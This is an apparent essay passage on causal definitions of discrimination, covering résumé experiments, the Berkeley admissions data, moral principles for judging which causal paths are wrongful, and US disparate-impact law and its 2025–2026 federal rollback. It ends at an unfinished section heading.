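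The assumptions people make when they read a name are easier to study. Researchers can ask readers what class background they infer from the name, or add information about class to the résumés and see whether the gap in callbacks shrinks. They would still have to decide whether to call the gap with or without that information discrimination.

### A bundle of sticks

The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016) accept that race has many components and compare it to a bundle of sticks. Researchers cannot change race as a whole, but they can change single components, such as a name, a neighbourhood or a dialect. On this view, the 2004 experiment measured the effect of one component. Changing every applicant's zip code would measure the effect of another, and Kilbertus and colleagues similarly define proxy discrimination by intervening on the proxy.

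Kohler-Hausmann objects that the components of race may not keep their effects when changed one at a time, because the meaning of each depends partly on the others. A researcher who sent employers in a city a huge number of applications under the name Jamal might even change what they associate with the name. Mossé and colleagues reply that a small experiment is unlikely to change these associations, although a large change in policy could.

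The metaphor also conflates two different relations. Weinberger (2024), in *Discrimination Through the Lens of Philosophy of Science*, notes that Sen and Wasow describe a name on a résumé as a *proxy* for the bundle, but in studies of differences within a racial group they describe the sticks as *explaining* the bundle. A name could be a good proxy for race without being a component of it. If it is only one of many components, a résumé experiment does not show how employers would respond to the others.

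### Signals of race

Weinberger proposes that a name is a signal of race and not part of it. The 2004 researchers manipulated the signal as if they were changing race, so they measured the effect of race along one path. This account keeps the structure of the loan graph, in which race, names and zip codes are separate variables.

Weinberger supports the proposal with the philosopher Ron Mallon's distinction between the *central* criteria that determine a person's race in a society and the *indicative* criteria by which other people recognise it. Someone who passes as white meets the indicative criteria for being white but not the central ones. Kohler-Hausmann claims that a researcher who tests the effect of race by changing skin colour must assume that race is nothing more than skin colour. On Mallon's account, the researcher need not assume this, because skin colour can indicate race without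 being all there is to it.

Mossé and colleagues think Weinberger's approach avoids the modularity problem only by abandoning the thick view. To keep every variable separate from race, Weinberger would have to treat universities, social class and even subordination as signals too, which would leave little of race except appearance and ancestry. They also doubt that a name is an isolated signal, because it can affect how employers interpret an applicant's university, home town and work experience.

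Weinberger thinks that researchers may treat race as separate from other things if it is independent enough for the experiment at hand, even if the separation is not exact, just as physicists ignore most of the universe when they study a small system. The critics have shown only that race and qualifications might be inseparable in employers' minds, not that they are. He also observes that Kohler-Hausmann rejects a common explanation of why résumé experiments work, but not the experiments themselves, so it is unclear what she would have researchers do differently.

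This is probably the simplest reply for someone who holds the thin view. It works better for names than for zip codes, because a name on a résumé does little except inform the reader, whereas a neighbourhood also affects a person's schooling, safety and wealth.

### Race at a higher level

Mossé and colleagues keep the thick view but reject the assumption, which they find on both sides of the debate, that race and everything connected with it must appear in one model. They use a lower-level model containing features such as names, ancestry, education and addresses, and a higher-level model containing race. A mapping called an *alignment* specifies which combinations of lower-level features count as which race.

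Their illustration is a bird trained to peck at red things. One model describes objects by shade (crimson, scarlet, cyan, turquoise) and the other by colour, and the alignment maps the first two shades to red and the others to blue. The alignment is *causally consistent* if changing a shade and then translating the result into the colour model gives the same answer as translating first and then changing the colour. Replacing crimson with cyan stops the bird from pecking, as does replacing red with blue, so the alignment is consistent. Changing the colour always means changing the shade, but modularity has to hold only *within* each model.

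Many different people could have sent either of two résumés in the 2004 experiment. Suppose that most people who might have sent Jamal's are Black and most who might have sent Greg's are white. If the alignments are consistent, then

P(callback | do(race = white)) − P(callback | do(race = Black)) = P(callback | do(résumé = Greg's)) − P(callback | do(résumé = Jamal's))

and the experiment measured an effect of race itself, even if names are part of race.

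Consistency is hard to satisfy. Replacing "Harvard" with "Howard", a historically Black university, would also change the applicant's likely race, but it might affect callbacks more or less than replacing "Greg" with "Jamal". The loan model has the same problem. Suppose a Black applicant with a low income and a flagged zip code has a 10 percent chance of approval. Suppose also that race includes both the entry on the application form and the address, and that anyone whose form says "white" counts as white. Changing only the form raises her chance to 15 percent, while changing her address as well raises it to 55 percent. She counts as white either way, so "the effect of race" could be 5 or 45 percentage points. An analyst could average the two, but Mossé and colleagues accept that how to combine such effects is partly a normative question. They also leave open whether any plausible alignment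 for race is even approximately consistent across situations.

The comparison may also involve unusual people. The résumé paired with Greg's name may be typical of white applicants but rare among Black ones, so we could learn little from the experiment about how employers treat most Black applicants. Mossé and colleagues think an unusual comparison can still be the right one. For instance, a researcher might believe that Black graduates of mostly white schools should have the same chances as their white classmates. But that is a judgement about who deserves equal treatment, and it does not follow from the alignment.

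Two-level models also create a problem for path-specific definitions. If address is a component of race, no arrow runs from race to zip code, so the 15-point redlining effect is no longer an effect of race through another variable. The bank's use of addresses can still count as racial discrimination, but not as indirect discrimination as Zhang and colleagues define it. Income can remain a mediator only if it is not also a component of race.

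Finally, Mossé and colleagues use the two levels to separate two meanings that "because of her race" can have. Their example is Oona, who is not allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. We can ask whether she would be allowed to watch it if she were an adult, or if the rules for children were different. Similarly, we can ask whether the bank would have approved a Black applicant if she had been white, or if being Black had not been tied to certain neighbourhoods. If the bank kept its current rule, the path-specific effect through zip code would answer the second question for Black applicants on average. But in a city without segregation, the bank might never have flagged those zip codes, and we cannot tell from its loan records what rule it would have used.

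## Which paths are impermissible: the moral arguments

Even if an analyst can separate race from address and income, measuring each path does not determine which ones a bank may use. Calling the income path explainable requires a moral reason. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several principles, which lead to different conclusions about income, zip codes that accurately predict default, and graduate admissions at Berkeley.

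### Berkeley, 1973

Berkeley's admission rates of 44 percent for men and 35 percent for women date from 1973, when 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied for graduate study there. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of the applications:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
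|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| Total | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments. But just over half of the men, compared with 7 percent of the women, applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. Freedman and colleagues calculate that if men and women had applied to the six departments in the same proportions, 39 percent of the men and 43 percent of the women would have been admitted.

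In the original analysis, published in *Science* in 1975, the statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues concluded that the admissions committees had been fair on the whole. They blamed socialisation and schooling, which steered women towards fields that were more crowded and less well funded. In his causal reading, Pearl also excuses the path through department and asks only whether sex affected admission directly. Kilbertus and colleagues describe this as the sceptic's view, with department choice as a resolving variable.

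We can calculate the path-specific effects from the table. If the women had applied to the same departments but been treated as men, 30 percent would still have got in, so the direct effect is about zero. If they had applied where the men did but still been treated as women, 51 percent would have got in, so the effect through department is 21 percentage points.

These figures rest on the assumption that nothing unrecorded affected both where people applied and whether they got in. For example, the women who applied to department A may have had a high admission rate because they were unusually well qualified, not because the department favoured them.

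### Only the direct path

The simplest principle is that only the direct path is wrong. The argument is that decision-makers are responsible for their own reasons, race and sex are bad reasons, and other people are responsible for whatever made the applicants different. The Berkeley case supports this view, since it seems unfair to blame a committee that ignored sex for what schools had done years before. But Weinberger observes that the scholars who rely on a direct-effect view have not yet defended it systematically.

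One problem is that a lender could choose which zip codes to label risky in order to exclude Black applicants. If its software never received anyone's race, the direct effect of race would be zero, even though race was the lender's reason for adopting the rule. A graph of individual applications does not contain that reason.

Affirmative action in college admissions presents the opposite problem. Nilforoshan and colleagues describe a committee that wants to consider race directly but block any influence it has through cultural bias in standardised tests. Supporters of such a policy accept the direct path and object to an indirect one, so directness cannot be their reason for thinking a path wrong.

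Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, suggests a reason to treat direct discrimination more strictly than indirect discrimination. She thinks that classifying people explicitly by race or sex is more likely to demean them. Indirect discrimination can still be wrong for other reasons, so her argument does not excuse all other paths.

### Relevance to the decision

Under another principle, a path is impermissible if its mediator has nothing to do with the purpose of the decision. *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) cites a version from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who requires the grounds for selecting people to be rationally related to whatever justifies having the positions. Nepotism fails this requirement, as does a strength test for a desk job.

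A path through income to a loan decision is permissible because lenders need to know who can repay. A path through department choice to admission is easy to justify, since a history department can only admit people who apply to it. But Berkeley also decided how many places each department had. If it had given engineering more places per applicant because engineers were mostly men, the arrow from department to admission would also need a justification.

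A zip code that accurately predicts default also passes this test. In the imaginary town of Milton, borrowers in flagged zip codes default more often than others of the same race, so address is relevant to a lender. But race can be relevant in the same sense. In Ashby, Black borrowers default more often than white ones, and a lender that knew nothing else about them could use race to predict repayment. Most people would forbid this, and their reason may also apply to zip codes.

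One such reason is that an accurate rule can help create the facts it relies on. Eidelson describes employers who hire fewer Black applicants because they expect them to have fewer skills. This gives Black workers less reason to invest in skills, so the expectation remains accurate. Lenders who avoid a district could similarly leave its residents unable to repair or sell their houses, making defaults there more likely.

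### Control

We might instead object to a path if its mediator is outside people's control. The premise is that nobody should lose out because of something they could not have chosen. Hellman gives the example of Brett, whose father and older brother are in prison. Having relatives in prison predicts reoffending, so a parole board could count this against him. The same objection would apply to a bank that penalised people for their childhood address.

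Lack of control over a trait is not enough to make a causal path through it wrong. A hospital may refuse to employ a surgeon whose hands shake, although she did not choose the tremor. Lack of control is not necessary either, because people can change their religion and it is still wrong to reject them for it.

The principle is also hard to apply to the Berkeley case. Applicants chose their departments voluntarily, which seems to make the path permissible, but the university may have been partly responsible for some of those choices. Some women may have avoided a department because it had treated women badly or advertised itself as a place for men.

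### Compounding injustice

Hellman's own principle depends on how people came to have the characteristic. An actor compounds an injustice when she both makes its harm worse and takes the injustice, or its immediate effects, as her reason for acting. Hellman imagines Amy, whose partner abuses her. Abused women are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that sets accurate prices will charge Amy more, and the abuse will also cost her money. If only one insurer refused to charge abused women more, it would lose customers to the others, so Hellman thinks a law may be necessary. She cites a count of 42 US states that have banned at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

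The insurer in this example acts on the abuse itself, whereas an employer who rejects Aliyah, a graduate of unjustly underfunded schools, acts only on her lack of skills. Hellman thinks the employer still bears some responsibility, because it chose its criteria in a society where injustice affects people's skills. Hellman (2017), in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, traces the idea to a 1969 US case about a seniority system that kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs.

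On this view, the income path in the loan model may also be impermissible. Hellman's example is Darnell, who earns less than he should because employers discriminated against him. A lender that rejects him for his low salary extends the harm from his job to his housing. Using credit history, health and marital status instead might not help, since the discrimination could have affected all of these too.

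More accurate data would not solve the problem. Hellman separates injustice that makes data wrong, as when biased managers underrate women, from injustice that the data record correctly. Better measurement corrects the managers' ratings but not Darnell's salary, which really is low. Likewise, if people live in the flagged zip codes because of segregation, the objection remains even though Milton's zip codes predict default.

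Hellman claims only that compounding an injustice is a reason against an action, and the bank's need for repayment can outweigh that reason. She accepts that the principle may help only applicants who fall just short of the cut-off. The causal definitions have no obvious way to include a reason that can be outweighed. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, a mediator either is a redlining attribute or is not, so income would have to count as fully discriminatory or not at all.

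The arrow from race to income does not show whether injustice produced the difference, either. Hellman says her claim is about injustice causing the correlation between a protected trait and income, not about the trait itself causing low income. To apply her principle, an analyst could add past injustice to the graph as a separate variable and trace the paths from it. This would also cover a white applicant from an underfunded school, whose complaint does not correspond to any path from race. The history will seldom be certain, but Hellman thinks a decision-maker should act on the best evidence and give the principle less weight when the evidence is weaker.

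Hellman's principle probably excuses Berkeley's departments even if schools had unjustly steered women towards crowded fields. A department that rejects a woman because it has too many applicants worsens the harm of that steering, but its reason for rejecting her is neither the steering nor any effect the steering had on her abilities. Similarly, Hellman holds that a business that opens near a competitor weakened by a robbery compounds the robbery only if the robbery, or the trouble it caused, is the reason for opening. A woman would have a stronger complaint if a department rejected her for lacking mathematics that her school had discouraged her from studying.

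### Would the criterion be useful in a just world?

Eidelson thinks Hellman's principle appeals to people because of other concerns. Suppose a state releases some prisoners early, and having been abused as a child predicts reoffending. Many people would object if the state counted the abuse against a prisoner. Now suppose the state uses a personality test that measures how prone someone is to violence, and one man scores badly because he was abused as a child. This trait would matter even in a world without child abuse, and the state does not consider its cause. Eidelson thinks the state does this man no special wrong, and owes him what it owes any other prisoner who is equally dangerous, badly off and responsible for his situation.

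Eidelson thinks Amy's insurer is still troubling because of the attitude it expresses. By treating her abuse as just another actuarial variable, it seems to accept the abuse. He supports this with the case of a wealthy woman who has recently immigrated from Africa and loses an opportunity because of a generalisation about Black candidates. The generalisation holds only because of racial injustice in America, but she has suffered little of it, so there is hardly any injustice to compound. The decision still seems objectionable in the same way. Hellman replied that compounding injustice is wrong regardless of what it expresses, and that she and Eidelson may have different intuitions.

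Eidelson's distinction offers a better defence of the usual labels in the loan model than Zhang and colleagues give. Income would help to predict repayment even in a just society, but zip code might not if the flagged districts are risky only because lenders and governments neglected them for decades. A bank that uses zip codes, unlike one that uses income, would then be exploiting an injustice. But this defence depends on the district's history, and would not apply to an area where people default more often because its main employer closed.

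### Treating people as individuals

In earlier work, Eidelson focused on discrimination that fails to respect people's equality or autonomy. A related principle requires decision-makers to treat people as individuals, by giving weight to what each person has done with her own life. For example, an applicant in a flagged zip code may have paid her rent on time for ten years. If the bank could easily check this but rejects her because of her neighbours' defaults, she has a reasonable complaint, even if the zip code predicts default accurately on average.

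The principle cannot forbid all generalising. A bank can learn from an applicant's income or rent payments only because it knows how other people with similar records behaved. The principle can at most require the bank to use evidence more specific to the applicant when this is available at a reasonable cost.

A bank could do all this and still leave a large racial gap. Eidelson imagines an employer who knows for certain which candidates would do the job best. This employer doesn't judge anyone by a group average, but if past opportunities were unequal, the people hired will still be disproportionately white and male. Eidelson thinks there is a serious objection to this result, and that the moral case for anti-discrimination rules never depended much on assessing individuals impartially.

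### Leaving the group worse off

Eidelson objects to what he calls patterned inequality. When disadvantage follows race, it does damage that the same amount of inequality would not do if it were unrelated to race. It makes stereotypes statistically accurate and concentrates poverty in social networks already cut off from opportunities. Prediction adds to the problem because people from disadvantaged groups who would succeed tend to look less promising in advance.

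This objection applies even when nobody has committed an earlier wrong. For example, it covers a minimum height for prison guards, which excludes many women. Hellman acknowledges that her principle does not apply to this rule, because no past injustice made women shorter than men.

The objection fails if closing a path would make the group worse off. Eidelson mentions a bank that relaxes its criteria and lends to people who then lose their homes. Suppose a successful loan adds $20,000 to a family's wealth, while a default costs it $60,000. Lending then benefits a group on average only if fewer than a quarter of borrowers default. In Milton's flagged zip codes, where 17.8 percent default, each loan adds about $5,800 on average, so refusing applicants there harms them. If 30 percent defaulted, each loan would cost borrowers $4,000 on average, and the same refusals would protect them. The path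 from race through zip code to the decision could be the same in both cases.

In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that a disadvantage to a group need not be unjust, because a group can do badly on one benefit even when the overall distribution is just. He also thinks justice is owed to individuals, and group averages hide how benefits are distributed within the group. A bank could narrow its racial gap by approving only the richest Black applicants it now rejects, without helping the poorest.

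His last argument is that treating indirect discrimination as unjust in itself commits us to strict equality, which seems to favour "levelling down", such as narrowing the gap in the loan model by treating white applicants as badly as Black ones. *Is indirect discrimination unjust?* also points out that it is difficult to specify what counts as disadvantaging a group and which groups matter. For example, a policy might help Black applicants as a whole while harming Black women. These arguments mean that a gap between groups is not enough to prove injustice, though they don't show that using zip codes is harmless.

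The table shows how each principle applies to the three cases:

| A path is wrong if… | Income in the loan model | Department at Berkeley | Accurate zip code |
|---|---|---|---|
| it is direct | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| the mediator is irrelevant | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| the mediator is outside people's control | Partly wrong | Allowed if the choice was free | Wrong for people who cannot move |
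| it compounds injustice | Some reason against | Probably allowed | Some reason against, if segregation explains addresses |
| it fails to treat people as individuals | Allowed | Allowed | Wrong if better evidence is easy to get |
| it leaves the group worse off | Depends on default rates | Depends on what women lose | Depends on default rates |

### Is the path wrong, or the effect?

Weinberger asks whether discrimination is linked to a path or to the effect along it, a question all these principles leave open. The answer matters when effects cancel. In the Berkeley table, the direct effect on women is close to zero because their higher admission rates in some departments offset their lower rates in others. If all six departments had admitted women at the men's rates, about 34 fewer women would have got into A, B, D and F combined, and about 34 more into C and E.

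Some of these differences may be due to chance or to applicants' qualifications. But suppose the committees did favour women in some departments and men in others, so that the average effect of sex was zero even though every committee considered it. A woman whom department C rejected because of her sex would still have a complaint, and the university could not answer it by pointing to another woman whom department A favoured. This suggests that the moral objection is to the path from sex to the decision, even when the average effect is zero.

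Kilbertus and colleagues' example of corrected home values suggests that a path is not wrong in itself. Their bank subtracts the neighbourhood's contribution to the value of an applicant's home, so address enters the calculation by two routes that cancel for *every* applicant. If paths themselves were wrong, this correction would be wrong, even though changing the neighbourhood would not change anyone's score. It is more plausible that effects matter, but that we should look for them in individuals, or at least in narrow groups, rather than in the average. Since individual effects are often impossible to compute, an auditor may have to treat a direct path as a warning that somebody could be losing out.

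Which paths are impermissible also depends on why we object to discrimination. If we object because it harms people, a path that never changes a decision is harmless. But if we object because it demeans people, a committee that deducts points for being a woman and then adds them back for some other reason may still do wrong, even if every woman gets the same result she would have gotten without either adjustment.

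### Hu's circularity objection

Hu suspects that the labels "fair" and "unfair" only repeat what we already believed, and her concern applies to all of these principles. In Phenomenal World, she argues that our judgements about outcomes shape the causal graph, not the other way round. If she is right, we would need a view about discrimination before we could label any path, although the method was supposed to provide that view.

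She gives the example of Stuyvesant, an elite public high school in New York that admitted fewer than ten Black students. She thinks that to decide whether this was unfair, we need to ask what such schools are for and how much their racial balance matters, and that causal paths will not help. She also thinks we can judge whether the health gap between Black and white Americans is unjust without working out how healthy Black people would have been in a counterfactual world.

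Hu is right that a causal graph cannot supply the moral principle, but judging an outcome can still depend on knowing its cause. At Berkeley, the 9-point gap between men's and women's overall admission rates could have come from biased committees, departments that drove women away, or earlier schooling. These would be different wrongs with different remedies, and the overall rates do not distinguish between them.

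People also cannot change the labels freely if they have to justify them with a principle. Someone who excuses income because it would predict repayment in a just society has to accept what the same principle implies about test scores and criminal records. Adjusting the principle to get the desired answer about loans may produce an unacceptable answer about parole. In his dispute with Hellman, Eidelson urges readers to examine the principles behind their verdicts as well as the verdicts themselves. Judgements about outcomes still play a part, but they can turn out to be mistaken.

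Some of the causal claims behind the labels can be tested too. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) develops a statistical test based on inequalities that Pearl derived in 1995. For each department, the test calculates the share of all male applicants to the university who applied there and got in, calculates the same share for women, and keeps the larger. It does the same for applicants who were rejected there, then adds the two numbers. If sex affected admission only through the choice of department, no department's sum can exceed 1, even if unrecorded qualifications affected both where people applied and whether they got in.

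The largest sum for the six departments in the table is 0.32, in department C. The data are therefore compatible with no direct path, but they do not prove that none exists, because committees could have discriminated a good deal without bringing any sum near 1.

Labels can also show where people disagree. Suppose two regulators accept the loan graph, but one objects to the direct path and the zip-code path and finds 28 points of discrimination, while the other also objects to the income path and finds 36. They may disagree about whether discrimination by employers caused the income gap, and research on wages could help resolve that. Or they may agree about the cause of the gap but disagree about whether a bank has to take it into account, which more data will not settle. Hu herself allows that drawing causal diagrams might be productive for public debate.

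## How US law treats paths and proxies

US law divides discrimination into disparate treatment and disparate impact, which roughly match direct and indirect discrimination. But neither legal category corresponds exactly to a set of causal paths.

### Changing one thing at a time

In a disparate-treatment case, courts often ask whether the decision would have been the same if the person's race or sex had been different. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described this "but-for" test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. The test resembles the natural direct effect, but its result depends on what the court holds fixed.

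*Bostock* concerned employers who had fired workers for being gay or transgender. The Court imagined a male and a female employee who are both attracted to men, and reasoned that an employer who fires only the man treats him worse because of his sex. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the two employees also differ in sexual orientation, and that an employer might fire gay men and lesbians alike.

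In a causal graph, an employee's sex and the sex of the people he is attracted to would together determine his orientation, and orientation would lead to the firing. If an analyst holds orientation fixed, sex has no direct effect. The Court instead held attraction to men fixed and found disparate treatment.

The but-for test can therefore cover an effect that passes through a mediator. But the Court's reasoning does not imply that refusing a Black applicant because of her zip code is always disparate treatment, even if she would probably have lived elsewhere if she were white. A bank can act on an address without considering race, whereas the Court held that an employer cannot act on sexual orientation without taking sex into account. The Court distinguished this from acting on traits that are merely associated with sex.

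Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer can also be liable if race or sex was a "motivating factor" in a decision it would have made anyway, even though the direct effect of race or sex on that worker's outcome is then zero.

### The steps of an impact claim

Disparate-impact law began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which Black workers challenged a high school diploma requirement. According to the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. Employees without diplomas had done the better-paid jobs well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Black workers. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) quotes the Court's description of such requirements as "unrelated to measuring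 job capability".

Congress wrote the theory into Title VII in 1991. A claim has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the same purpose.

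Housing claims follow similar steps, but courts differ on who must prove the last one (Nixon Peabody, *HUD Rescinds Disparate Impact Regulations*, 2026).

At step 1, the plaintiff has to identify a practice, but the path that a causal audit measures can include several practices. Suppose the bank in the loan model stops considering race but still uses zip code and income. It approves 35 percent of Black applicants and 58 percent of white applicants. Of this 23-point gap, 15 points come through zip code and 8 through income. If the bank stopped using zip codes, the gap would fall by 15 points, so the practice and the path have the same effect. But if the bank also demanded larger deposits in flagged districts, the effect through zip code would combine two practices, and the plaintiff would have to challenge each one.

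The effect of a practice can be easier to calculate than the effect along a path. The bank described earlier approves everyone with a high income and an unflagged zip code. When income affects where people live, the bank's records narrow the redlining effect only to between 8 and 18 points. But if the bank dropped the address requirement, it would approve all high earners, or 40 percent of Black applicants and 60 percent of white applicants. The approval gap would fall from 36 points to 20, and this calculation requires no assumption about what anyone would have earned as a member of another race.

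Identifying the practice that caused a disparity can still be difficult. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a Dallas group argued that a state agency had approved too many tax credits for low-income housing in Black districts and too few in white suburbs. The Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, but that plaintiffs must show which policy caused a racial imbalance. The group later lost in the trial court because it had not isolated such a policy. Under Title VII, by contrast, workers may challenge a whole hiring process if its parts cannot be separated, which could help them challenge a model that combines hundreds of inputs.

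Business necessity is the closest legal counterpart to calling a path explainable, but it applies to a practice and not just to a mediator. Until July 2026, the official commentary on federal credit rules used the example of a minimum income for an overdraft. Such a requirement might exclude more women and minority applicants, but it was likely to be lawful if the lender could show it was related to creditworthiness *for the amount of credit involved*. A bank that required an income of $150,000 for a $500 overdraft would probably fail this test. A reasonable minimum would use the same path, race → income → loan, so a definition that labels income explainable would excuse both requirements.

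Step 3 requires a comparison with a rule that the bank does not use. For example, a plaintiff might show that applicants' rent payments predict repayment as well as income does, with a smaller racial gap. The bank's use of income could then be unlawful even though income is relevant to lending. A causal graph of the bank's current rule does not contain the alternative, so the plaintiff would need to model that rule too.

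The burden of proof also matters when data do not determine an effect. Zhang and colleagues report "unknown" when the threshold falls between their bounds, but a court still has to decide the case. Uncertainty about whether a practice causes a disparity favours the defendant, because the plaintiff has to prove causation, and uncertainty about whether the practice is necessary favours the plaintiff.

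### Deliberate redlining

A lender that flags zip codes in order to exclude Black borrowers commits disparate treatment under US law, even if its software never receives anyone's race. Zhang and colleagues would classify the effect as indirect discrimination because their graph does not contain the lender's reason for the rule. If two banks had the same rule, records and path-specific effects but different reasons for the rule, only one might be liable for disparate treatment.

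In 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, removed disparate impact from those rules. Neutral criteria are still unlawful if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of protected characteristics. Hinshaw's *The CFPB's Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B* quotes this wording from the proposal, which the CFPB adopted without substantive changes.

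An analyst could look for evidence of intent by drawing a second graph that describes zip codes instead of applicants. In this graph, an arrow could run from an area's racial composition to the lender's decision to flag it. Suppose 40 zip codes have the same default rate, and 20 are mostly Black and 20 mostly white. If the lender flagged 18 of the mostly Black areas and 4 of the mostly white ones, race probably influenced the choice, although differences in house prices or another factor might explain part of the pattern.

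But a model can produce the same pattern without anyone intending it. In Grabowicz and colleagues' example, a model trained on biased decisions kept much of the racial gap even though the lender had withheld race from it. Nobody designed it to disadvantage a racial group, so the new credit rule probably does not cover the model.

The lender might not be liable for disparate treatment even if it discovered the gap and kept the model because it was profitable. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory purpose means acting "because of" an adverse effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. European law can treat some uses of a proxy as direct discrimination even without intent.

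### A college's default rate

Massachusetts challenged the student-loan company Earnest over its use of a variable much like zip code. The state's attorney general announced a settlement on July 10, 2025 (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025, *Disparate Impact Lives*). The terms appear in the Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, an agreement in place of a lawsuit.

Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the "cohort default rate", a federal figure for how often borrowers from a particular college default. The model's score helped to determine whether applicants got a loan and at what interest rate. The attorney general alleged that the variable was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. In a causal graph, the path would be

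race → college → college's default rate → loan

Like a zip code, the default rate judges an applicant partly by what other people have done.

The settlement includes no measurement of this path. The attorney general's office gave no figure for the disparity and did not separate the variable's effect from those of income or credit history. It alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact, and that employees had chosen variables without firm procedures for checking whether those variables predicted default. The second allegation bears on business necessity, because a lender that has not checked whether a variable predicts default will struggle to show that it needs the variable.

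Earnest denied the allegations. Because it settled, no court decided whether the default rate was necessary or whether there was a better alternative. The company agreed to pay $2.5 million, test its models every year, and stop using either the default rate or the rank of an applicant's college.

The attorney general argued that using the variable violated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and was also an unfair practice under state consumer law. A state bringing the same case today would have more reason to emphasise state law, because the CFPB no longer accepts disparate-impact claims under the federal act.

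### The federal retreat

In the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), federal agencies promised to apply existing civil rights laws to automated systems. A year later, in April 2025, President Trump ordered the government to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Several agencies have since acted on the order or adopted the same position:

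- **Federally funded programmes.** Title VI of the Civil Rights Act prohibits racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The Justice Department removed impact liability from its Title VI rules in December 2025. The health department followed with a final rule in 2026, which KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes.
- **Housing.** The Department of Housing and Urban Development, or HUD (2026), proposed in January to delete its impact rule under the Fair Housing Act and leave the matter to the courts. In August it proposed to remove impact liability from its Title VI rules as well.
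- **Credit.** The CFPB issued its final rule in April 2026, and the rule took effect on July 21. The law firm Venable notes in *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement.
- **Employment.** In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) were unconstitutional.
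- **Consumer protection.** The Federal Trade Commission has given up impact cases too. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, it argues that they exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race.

These actions do not repeal any statute. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the Justice Department's employment opinion binds only the EEOC. Workers can still bring impact claims under Title VII. HUD cannot overturn *Inclusive Communities* by deleting its housing rule.

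The law is less certain for credit, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB argues that the act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race but has no wording about the effects of a practice. The Fair Housing Act, by contrast, makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and the Court relied on that phrase in *Inclusive Communities*.

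Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report in which the committee wrote that cases such as *Griggs* were "intended to serve as guides in the application of this Act". Two federal appeals courts have found that the act covers disparate impact, and two others have assumed so without deciding. The CFPB replies that the text matters more than the Senate report, and that these courts barely analysed it. The report is strong evidence of what the committee expected. But the Supreme Court now gives the text priority, so the CFPB's reading has a good chance of being upheld, although judges do not have to defer to it.

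The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to challenge the rule on October 29, 2026, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* mentions another suit in Washington, D.C.

### The states and the mortgage bankers

In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Massachusetts, defended disparate impact in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They argue that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress or change state law. They also think impact claims can uncover well-disguised intentional discrimination.

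New Jersey had gone further in December 2025 with a detailed rule on impact claims in housing, lending, employment and other areas. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on September 3, 2026. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes the association's objections. The association says that plaintiffs can rely on national or state population figures instead of a lender's own applicants, and need not show that a disparity is large or statistically significant. In housing and lending, the business also has to prove that *no* less discriminatory alternative existed. The association claims that the rule violates constitutional equal protection and conflicts with federal law. No judge had ruled on these claims at the time of Romero's report.

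The objection to population figures is only partly convincing. When people do not apply because they expect to be refused, a lender's records understate the effect of its rule, and population figures could reveal that these people are missing. But population figures also include people who do not want a loan, so a plaintiff who relies on them alone could blame the lender for a difference in demand.

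The objection about the burden of proof is stronger. A lender can test only the alternatives it knows about. If it had to rule out every possible model, it could lose even when nobody had found a better one. The objection's strength therefore depends largely on whether New Jersey requires a reasonable search or something closer to certainty.

### Does impact liability force race-conscious decisions?

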